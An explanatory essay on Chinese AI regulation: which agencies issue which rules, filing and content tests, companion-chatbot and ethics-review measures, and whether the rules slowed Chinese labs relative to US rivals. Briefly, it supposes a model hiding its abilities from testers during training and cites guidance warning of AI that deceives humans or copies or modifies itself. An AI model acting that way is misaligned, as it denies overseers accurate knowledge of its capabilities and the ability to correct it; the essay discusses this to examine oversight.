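# Is China's AI Regulation a Real Constraint or a Signal to Rivals? How the Answer Shapes American AI Policy

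## What has China announced about AI, and what is the disagreement?

The Chinese government steers AI through ministry rules, technical standards, national plans and diplomatic proposals rather than through a single law or regulator. It has added to these measures every year since 2022, when its first binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", a remark that The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports alongside several years of official warnings. Over the same period Chinese developers have closed most of the gap with their leading American rivals. An August 2026 Barron's article carried by Mint summarized the government's two instructions to the industry as "move fast, and stay inside the lines."

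Observers disagree about how much China's announcements matter. Some see real limits on developers, while others see a message to foreign governments, cover for rapid AI development, or an extension of censorship to AI. The answer matters to Americans because opponents of regulating U.S. developers often argue that China will not restrain its own.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Many leading Chinese frontier models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The difference matters to regulators because nobody can recall published weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that open weights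 do not necessarily come with the training data or unrestricted rights to modify the model. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a Chinese guidance document, describes signs of it already and calls for vigilance.

### Who makes the policy

The most important body is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which began by managing online content. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that the CAC expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms between 2020 and 2022. It thereby overtook the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which had coordinated the first national AI plan. The CAC now leads on most AI-specific rules. It also runs and enforces filing, the registration and security assessment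 that a public generative AI service must complete before launch. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, the CAC opened a nationwide enforcement campaign in April 2026 and a public complaints platform in June.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, advocates growth. It was the second of seven agencies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment explains that signature order is one way the Chinese system ranks ministries, and that the ranking affects budgets and careers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the industry it helps regulate. The Ministry of Commerce keeps the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. It has added to the catalogue regularly since 2001, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's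 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical tests under the CAC's guidance. Outsiders can take part. Concordia AI, a safety research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, reported that it had been admitted to TC260's AI safety working group in an issue of its newsletter AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

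### How strongly each document binds

The legal force of a Chinese document depends on its type, and even specialists can misclassify one. In its running list of Chinese AI rules, the law firm Morrison Foerster places the binding 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content under a heading for non-mandatory standards.

China's highest-ranking rules are laws passed by the National People's Congress or its standing committee. The closest China has to an AI law is one article in the revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The article commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening ethics and safety supervision. According to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China, it added no new legal requirements.

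Companies spend their time on departmental regulations, which rank a level lower and are usually titled "measures" or "provisions". The CAC or another ministry issues them, alone or jointly. They are mandatory even when the title includes "interim" or "trial".

China's national standards are coded GB if mandatory and GB/T if recommended, although Legal 500 notes that regulators and companies widely refer to recommended standards when they judge compliance. A mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) is being drafted, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. TC260 also publishes its own technical documents, including its 2024 security requirements for generative AI. Morrison Foerster lists these requirements as non-mandatory, but *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens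 U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats them as working restrictions on Chinese labs.

Guidance frameworks are even less binding. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that the AI Safety Governance Framework is not mandatory law, but that regulators can measure a company against it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC, after issuing its generative AI rules, was in no hurry to write more binding law and maintained its influence through TC260's annual updates. That claim needs some qualification, given the binding rules on labelling in 2025 and on AI companions in 2026.

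China's AI plans are addressed to officials more than to companies. The Carnegie Endowment describes the 2025 "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy, as "more like a policy meme" than a division of duties among ministries. The initiative still affects where money goes. In response, Liaoning province set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027.

Diplomatic initiatives bind nobody unless they become treaties, and one of China's has. On 6 November 2026 the legislature ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Ratification commits the Chinese state to the organisation but places no duty on companies such as DeepSeek.

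Two other types of document are hard to rank by legal force. The first is the opinions on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) explains that they guide the courts but are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. The second is drafts, which normally have no force, such as the data rules for AI developers that etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reported in late November. The Commerce Ministry's October export proposal is a partial exception because it came with a registration duty that applied immediately.

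The table dates most binding rules by the month they took effect and other documents by the month they were issued. Sources give conflicting dates for the ethics-review measures. AI Safety in China reports that they were published on 2 April 2026, while Legal 500 reports that they took effect in March.

| Date | Document and issuer | Legal force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan (State Council) | Plan | Morrison Foerster |
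| Mar 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms (CAC-led) | Binding regulation | Morrison Foerster |
| Jan 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis, i.e. deepfakes (CAC-led) | Binding regulation | Morrison Foerster |
| Aug 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI services (CAC, NDRC, five others) | Binding regulation | Morrison Foerster |
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Diplomatic proposal | Carnegie Endowment |
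| Feb 2024 | Basic security requirements for generative AI (TC260) | Formally non-mandatory | Morrison Foerster |
| 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan | Diplomatic proposal | Wong and Fedasiuk |
| Sep 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (TC260); version 2.0 in Sep 2025, 3.0 in Sep 2026 | Guidance | The Straits Times; TC260 |
| Jul 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Diplomatic proposal | Morrison Foerster |
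| Aug 2025 | "AI Plus" plan (State Council) | Plan | Morrison Foerster |
| Sep 2025 | Measures on labelling AI content (CAC-led), with standard GB 45438-2025 | Binding regulation and mandatory standard | Legal 500 |
| Jan 2026 | AI article in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Law, but no new duties for companies | AI Safety in China |
| Apr 2026 | AI ethics-review measures (MIIT and nine others) | Binding regulation | AI Safety in China |
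| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents (CAC, NDRC, MIIT) | Policy guidelines | The Standard |
| Jul 2026 | Interim Measures on AI companions (CAC and four others) | Binding regulation | AI Safety in China |
| Sep 2026 | Opinions on AI disputes (Supreme People's Court) | Guidance to courts | Greenberg Traurig |
| Oct 2026 | Additions to the export-control catalogue (Commerce, MOST) | Draft, with interim registration in force | ChinaTalk |
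| Nov 2026 | Ratification of the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | Treaty, binding on the state | People's Daily Online |
| Nov 2026 | Opinions on data rules for AI (National Data Administration) | Draft | etnet |

As of December 2026, China has no general AI law. The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft. Three groups of legal scholars have written their own drafts. In May 2026 the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists no AI law among the 14 drafts the council planned to send to the legislature. Two articles in state media that spring called such a law premature or inadvisable. In November an NDRC official repeated the promise of faster work, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The lack of a general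 law is weak evidence of lax control, though, because ministries can already bind companies by regulation.

### Limits on what, exactly?

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating limits on research, product launches, content and exports. Following one model through a Chinese company helps distinguish them.

Any rule that restricts engineers while they train a model and test it in-house is a limit on research. The 2023 generative AI rules do not apply at this stage, because they exclude research and development that the public cannot access. The 2026 ethics-review measures do apply, at least on paper, and require universities, institutes and companies to have a committee review AI projects before they proceed. AI Safety in China expects the measures' effect to depend on implementing details still to come.

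A company must file a model before offering it to the Chinese public. Once the service is running, content rules govern what it may answer and how its output must be labelled. Export controls restrict what may leave the country, such as through a sale of the technology to a foreign owner. Under the October draft, running a covered model on servers abroad would also count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. In most cases, an export control requires registration or a licence. It is not usually a ban, as the consultant Leonhard Xu stressed in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026). Open-weight release blurs the line between domestic launch and export, because a single upload makes a model available to users in China and abroad at the same time.

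Evidence about one of these limits is little help in judging the others. If a chatbot waits months for approval, the launch rules are constraining its developer, but the developer may still be training the next model without delay. So people who call China's AI rules strict and people who say China leaves its labs alone may both be right, if the first group is talking about content and the second about research.

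### Four readings

On the constraint reading, Chinese rules change what developers do and place a real burden on them. If that is correct, we should see delayed launches, abandoned products, penalties, and companies lobbying for softer text. Companies did lobby. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in 2023 Baidu and other large firms quietly pressed for changes to the CAC's draft rules on generative AI, and that the final version was milder. This lobbying is some evidence for the constraint reading, since companies rarely fight rules they can ignore.

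On the signal reading, the rules and statements are meant chiefly for foreign governments and publics. If so, China would make appealing statements to foreign audiences, time releases to suit summits, and do little to enforce the rules. Wong and Fedasiuk lean this way on China's diplomacy, allowing that it may be "more performative than substantive" and still win Beijing goodwill abroad. Timing is hard to use as a test, however. TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, with a full English text in the same document. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman pointed to it the next day, shortly before talks between Xi and Donald Trump, when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings. This fits the signal reading, but versions 1.0 and 2.0 had also come out in September, and Xinhua's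 *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) places the launch at the opening of national cybersecurity week, so the domestic calendar explains the date just as well.

The cover reading is that China's safety announcements hide or excuse continued rapid development. If so, safety language should multiply while binding limits on frontier research never arrive, and developers should behave the same after each announcement as before it. The charge of hiding is weaker than the charge of excusing, because China is open about its ambitions. The AI Plus plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and the drafters at TC260 rank promoting innovation as their first priority.

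According to the domestic-control reading, the rules exist mainly to maintain the Communist Party's control over information and society. If so, they should be strictest for systems that reach a mass audience and loosest inside the lab. The filing requirement fits this pattern because it applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", in Legal 500's wording. The Carnegie Endowment also predicts that the Party will tighten control when it feels technologically strong and loosen it when it feels behind, as it did after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

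All four readings can be true at once. The 2023 rules may delay a chatbot's launch because officials want to check its political answers, which makes them both a constraint and a tool of domestic control. Diplomats can then cite the same rules abroad while in-house research continues unaffected. Wong and Fedasiuk describe both performative diplomacy and heavy regulation at home that puts the regime's security first. The readings differ mainly on frontier AI. To address American worries about runaway AI, a constraint would have to set Chinese labs back by limiting what they may build, or how fast. Under the cover reading, no such limit exists, and under the domestic-control reading, none is likely until a model's capabilities threaten the Party itself.

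## What do the binding rules require, and do they reach research?

The most important rules for a Chinese chatbot are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures contain many duties but almost no numerical requirements, which come instead from a test that TC260 wrote for companies preparing to file. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) was the first final edition of that test, and American commentators still cite it. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but its introduction says it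 supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

### From training data to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is building a general-purpose chatbot from scratch for the Chinese public. The checks start with the data it collects. Article 7 of the Measures requires lawful sources, respect for intellectual property and, in most cases, consent for personal information. Under the 2025 standard, the company must sample each source, such as a web domain or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It samples again after collection, then filters everything with keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) or human spot checks. It may use foreign data if it combines this "reasonably" with domestic data. The 2024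 edition also banned training on information that Chinese cybersecurity rules block, but the 2025 standard omits that sentence.

The standard has two separate tests for training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content fails. After the data is filtered, a sample of 4,000 items must meet a stricter pass mark of 96%. Wong and Fedasiuk describe these as one test, in which a lab samples 4,000 items and blacklists the source if more than 5% fail.

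People then label some of the data, for instance by marking an answer as accurate or unsafe. Under Article 8, the company must write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and spot-check their work. The standard also requires labellers to pass an assessment, different people to do the labelling and the reviewing, and a reviewer to approve every item of safety data. Companies can be less strict in practice. In December 2026, the Ministry of Public Security described a leading developer whose suppliers did all the training of outsourced labellers without the developer's knowledge, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms inspected*.

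Next the company tests the model itself. The 90% pass mark and the 5% source limit are in the main text of the standard, while the other figures below come from an appendix of reference methods.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, checked once by people and once by software | At least 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
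| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| A single data source | Random sample, no size given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |

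Eight of the 31 risks fall under "socialist core values". That group starts with inciting subversion of state power but also includes terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine risks concern discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals such as defamation. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. All 31 are kinds of content, not capabilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or deceiving an evaluator.

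The 2024 edition did touch on capabilities, telling providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on malware and biological or chemical weapons. That instruction came with no test, so dropping it in 2025 probably changed little inside companies. But the edition companies now use addresses frontier risk less than the 2024 edition did.

The refusal tests require a general chatbot to refuse some questions and answer others. The questions it must answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by having the model refuse every political question and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

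The company builds its own question banks and updates them at least monthly. Under the 2024 edition, it could run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. A company that missed a requirement could explain why and describe its plan to meet it, and the overall result would be "partially met". If the company ran the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality had to sign the report, which the company submitted to the regulator at filing. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage on signatures. In a note on their English version, translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers.

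After the assessment, Article 17 requires the company to file if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a service. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter China, describes two routes. A company that develops, fine-tunes or independently deploys a model must file it. A company whose app just calls a model that someone else has filed needs only to register the app. Registration goes through local authorities, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) explains, so the national total of 1,245 filed services is not a count of Chinese models.

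Once an AI service launches, the content it generates must carry a visible label and a second one in the file's metadata. This requirement took effect in September 2025. The major Chinese platforms have published their labelling methods, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a Chinese-language legal review.

Once the chatbot is running, the company is legally responsible for its output as a producer of online content would be. When it finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, keep records of them and report them. The standard also calls for monitoring staff and a new in-house assessment after each important update. According to Mondaq, a TC260 guide from September 2025 calls for immediate reports of some serious incidents, including grave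 breaches of socialist core values that recur five times in a day or affect more than 10,000 users.

Regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly, order corrections and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. For a big developer, suspension is a more serious threat than fines, which come from other statutes. Mondaq's *China's Revised Cybersecurity Law* (2025) lists fines of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for ordinary failures to follow the state's graded cybersecurity scheme, and up to 2 million yuan when the consequences are severe, such as a large data breach.

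### Extra rules for companion chatbots

If the Hangzhou company gives its chatbot a personality and markets it as a friend, another regulation applies. The CAC and four other agencies published the final rules on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The law firm lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks that prompted them. The rules took effect on 15 July and make providers liable for breaches (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

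The final version covers less than the December 2025 draft. Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* (2026) reports that the final version applies only to sustained emotional interaction and leaves out customer-service bots and productivity tools. Many English summaries describe the draft, so their details may not apply to the final version. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) lists the draft's proposals for a break reminder after two hours of use, a special mode for minors, and a security assessment when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The draft would also have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's explicit consent, whereas AI Safety in China reported in a headline that China "bans AI partners for minors".

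These rules place real duties on a product. They have no bearing on how capable a model its developer may train.

### Where the Measures stop

Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) compared the final text with the stricter draft and read the exemption as covering research and internal applications.

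If the Hangzhou company trains a second, much stronger model and keeps it on its own servers, the Interim Measures do not require it to file with the CAC or submit test results. This exemption applies however capable the model is, because the Measures set no level of computing power or capability above which an unreleased model needs approval.

The company still has to consider the rules during training if it hopes to launch the model later, because the duties on data and labelling cover work done before launch, and a developer can't easily remove a banned source from a model already trained on it. The public-service rules therefore affect what goes into a training run, but they don't govern whether the run may happen or how powerful the model may be.

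The rules are less likely to apply if the company never launches the model and its own engineers use it to write code and run experiments. Sabio advises that filing generally isn't required for systems that only employees use or for internal research and development. This matters for recursive self-improvement because an AI system that does AI research needs no public users, so a company could automate much of its laboratory without the Measures ever applying.

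Publishing only the weights is harder to classify. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that releasing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. But the definition of a provider includes those who offer services through programming interfaces "and other means", so regulators could argue that it does. A second company that downloads the weights and runs a public chatbot on them in China is plainly a provider and, according to Sabio, must file the model it deploys. Nobody has a comparable duty for copies that people download and run privately.

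A developer that also offers its open-weight model as an app or a paid interface in China has to file it anyway, so in practice the question often doesn't come up. The effects of filing remain in the weights. Wong and Fedasiuk report that Chinese models still reflect the political content of their approved training data after researchers remove basic filters and run them locally. Since October 2026, some releases have also needed export registration under the interim scheme that ChinaTalk describes. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that, according to a state-affiliated account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration.

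### Ethics review starts earlier

One binding regulation does apply to research. In 2023, China issued general measures on science and technology ethics review, covering AI and other fields such as the life sciences. They made each institution responsible for reviewing its own projects and added review by outside experts for high-risk ones. An AI-specific version followed in 2026. Sources disagree about the month, probably because Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry gives the adoption date as 20 March, while Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the announcement on 3 April.

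Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains a full translation of the measures, which cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to, among other things, human dignity, public order, or life and health. They apply even if the public will never use the result.

The head of such a project applies to the institution's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the institution has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods, expected uses and funding, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members, drawn from AI, ethics, law and other fields, must attend a full review. They consider, for example, whether the system can cope with extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its operation. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project,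 require changes or reject it. It must check approved projects again, generally within 12 months, and it can suspend or end them.

Three kinds of work also need a second review by experts whom a local authority or ministry convenes:

- human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks

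A general-purpose language model could fall into the second category while still in development. Institutions must register their committees and these listed projects on a national platform and report on them each year. On paper, this gives Beijing a way to learn about some frontier research before any product exists.

Article 26 weakens this requirement by allowing projects to skip the expert review if they are already subject to filing or a similar procedure that covers ethics. The developer of a public chatbot might therefore avoid outside experts during development and deal with the regulator only at filing. A model that will never have public users has no filing to exempt it, so on a literal reading it would still need expert review. Whether anyone enforces the measures that way is unknown.

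Geopolitechs compares the system to the continuing oversight of medical research. The comparison fits the procedure, but it fits the reviewers less well, because a committee inside the company that wants the project to go ahead usually makes the first decision. The measures require companies to let the committee work independently, but the company supplies the committee's staff and budget. The list of high-risk work does not mention cyberattack skills, deception or recursive self-improvement. A strict committee could still raise all of these under "controllability" when reviewing a project that a lenient one could approve in a month.

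### Inspections, travel and investors

Regulators can also examine how a model was trained. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help. Once a company offers a public service, inspectors can ask how it built the underlying model.

Police inspected registered models and services across China in 2026. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies it inspected, according to Global Times, a state newspaper. More than 200 services had not implemented the graded cybersecurity scheme. Most operators had put their security resources into reducing inappropriate answers and had no verifiable controls over outputs and data flows. The newspaper didn't say how many companies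 were inspected and mentioned no penalties. Even so, the findings suggest that Chinese developers don't always follow the written rules, and that they have worked hardest on meeting the checks on what their chatbots say.

Other controls apply to researchers themselves. In March 2025, Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported that DeepSeek executives had barred some research and development staff from travelling abroad freely. It also reported that the government of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company is based, was screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. Both claims relied on unnamed sources. The Decoder cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether the travel limits came from DeepSeek's management or the government.

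By 2026 the government's role was clearer. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times, said that agencies now required some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg reported in September that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives.

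These limits apply to people in the lab whether or not their work ever becomes a product, so they constrain developers more directly than the research exemption would suggest. They may also lead engineers with international ambitions to leave China early or avoid the firms concerned. Their reported purpose, however, is to keep technology and talent in the country, and a researcher who can't travel abroad can still train the most capable model that the company's chips allow.

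### An outside evaluator during training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed that an independent evaluator work inside the lab with continuing access to training, and that checkpoints apply once a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. As Zhao pointed out to The Indian Express, this is a proposal, not American law. Chinese rules do not give outsiders a legal right to monitor training from inside a lab either. TC260's guidance asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is non-binding, as are its 2026 guides on AI agents.

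Suppose the Hangzhou company's next model starts hiding its abilities from its testers halfway through training. Under Amodei's proposal, an outsider with access to the training run might notice, and a checkpoint could apply before the company went further. Under the Chinese ethics measures, the project leader must report the changed risk to the committee, which can suspend the work. If the project is on the high-risk list, a significant change also requires a new expert review, unless the filing exception applies. These powers are stronger than one would expect from the research exemption in the 2023 Measures, but they depend on the company noticing the problem and choosing to report it.

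## Have the rules slowed Chinese AI?

China's rules have delayed some products and pushed some companies out of generative AI. It is much harder to find any effect on how capable the best Chinese models are, and American limits on computing power now look like the bigger obstacle.

The clearest signs that the rules slowed companies date from 2023, when filing was new. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, reports in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that some companies waited several months for regulators to approve their models. Others looked at the requirements and switched to industrial uses of AI. Sheehan doesn't name the companies, so it's hard to say whether any of them would have become a serious rival to OpenAI.

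Regulators did not cause every slow launch. The search company Baidu released its Ernie Bot chatbot by invitation only in March 2023. The Carnegie Endowment notes that this was a month before the CAC published even a draft of the generative AI rules. Baidu may have been waiting for rules it expected, or the product may not have been ready.

Filing has since become routine. The CAC counted 64 filed services in 2023, 238 in 2024 and 446 in 2025, for a total of 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The first months of 2026 were a little slower. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 filings in January and February, and a later Digital Policy Alert entry lists 72 in March and April. The latest national total is 1,245, so regulators have accepted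 almost 500 services in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

These figures suggest that filing is no longer much of a bottleneck, which fits Sheehan's observation that enforcement became more streamlined as regulators learned the technology. But they cover only approved services, not rejections, withdrawn applications, waiting times or companies that never applied. The count could have risen because approvals became quicker or because more companies applied.

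The burden also varies by company. The Barron's article in Mint says that compliance costs can favor large firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and that limits on data and content hinder consumer products most. If regulation makes a start-up give up on a chatbot, that is a real loss, but it won't show up in a comparison of the two countries' best models.

### Regulating while catching up

Sheehan argued in June 2026 that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations. When the generative AI rules took effect in mid-2023, China's best models were far behind and the gap looked likely to widen, but it narrowed. Sheehan uses this to answer people who say that regulating American AI would mean losing to China.

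Sheehan's essay attributes China's catching up far more to capital, researchers and computing power than to regulation, and does not say that the rules themselves helped. It also credits the way China regulated. Officials could issue narrow rules quickly and revise them, and companies helped to write the technical details.

China is a counterexample to the claim that any serious regulation is fatal to a country's AI industry. But we can't tell from this whether the rules slowed Chinese AI, or by how much, because nobody knows how it would have developed without them. The labs might have caught up a year sooner, or at the same time.

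Other things changed in those years too, including distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published in The Business Times in late November 2026, says that Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation. If distillation did help Chinese labs, it could have hidden a slowdown caused by regulation.

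China had heavy rules while it was catching up, but it was also loosening them. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have made developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs, a standard that the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible. Officials softened that draft and put off a general AI law because they feared falling behind, so they evidently thought that strict rules would slow Chinese AI.

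The rules' limited reach matters even more. Filing isn't required for in-house research, so China's experience offers some evidence about testing products before launch, but very little about what would happen to a country that limited AI training.

Sheehan's evidence is about timing and has no comparison group. A better test would start before August 2023 and compare Chinese companies building public chatbots, which had to be filed, with similar companies building business software, which did not. If the chatbot companies' models improved more slowly, the rules would be a plausible cause. The comparison could still mislead, because companies chose which market to enter, and those that left chatbots may already have been weaker.

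### How far behind is China?

Any claim that China has caught up depends on how the gap is measured, and the popular measures give different results. The most quoted figure, 2.7%, comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. That figure is based on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through a set of benchmarks in April 2026.

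The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes two indexes. Its Intelligence Index combines ten tests of office work, coding, science and factual reliability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the company occasionally changes the tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives the scores for late November. The Progress Index keeps a single scale over the years, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to calculate how long ago a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score.

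| Measure | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, in Stanford HAI | Users' votes on the top US and Chinese models | March 2026 | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI | US and Chinese models on combined benchmarks | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Government tests by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
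| Judgment by CSIS, a Washington think tank, quoted in Mint | Chinese and US frontier models | July 2026 | "months, not years" |
| Intelligence Index, in Tom's Hardware | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on ten tests | Late November 2026 | 65 against 47 |
| Progress Index, in Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first public closed model to match it | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The 2.7% gap is the least informative of these figures. Arena scores work roughly like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change the rankings or win rates, but it would shrink the gap to 1.6%. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

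That gap is small in points, but top Arena scores now rise slowly, so it can amount to a long time. In the last week of November 2026, the best American model had 1,527 points and the best Chinese one 1,488, again 39 apart, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site. Claude Opus 4.6, which had led in March, was still on the list with 1,503, so no Chinese model had yet matched the top American model of eight months earlier. Stanford concluded from the same data that the gap had "effectively closed," but it can equally be read as a lag of more than eight months.

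Arena also measures people's preferences, which don't always match a model's abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Progress Index but came eighth on Arena, a point below Opus 4.6. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can improve their Arena rankings by adapting to the platform.

Measures in months are easier to interpret, but a lag grows every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model hadn't changed. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

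The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably more accurate. The gap also varies by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3 did far worse than the newest frontier models at hacking tasks in the same month that it came third on general tests.

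A model's score can also change when the method of scoring changes. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October and 47 in late November. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between.

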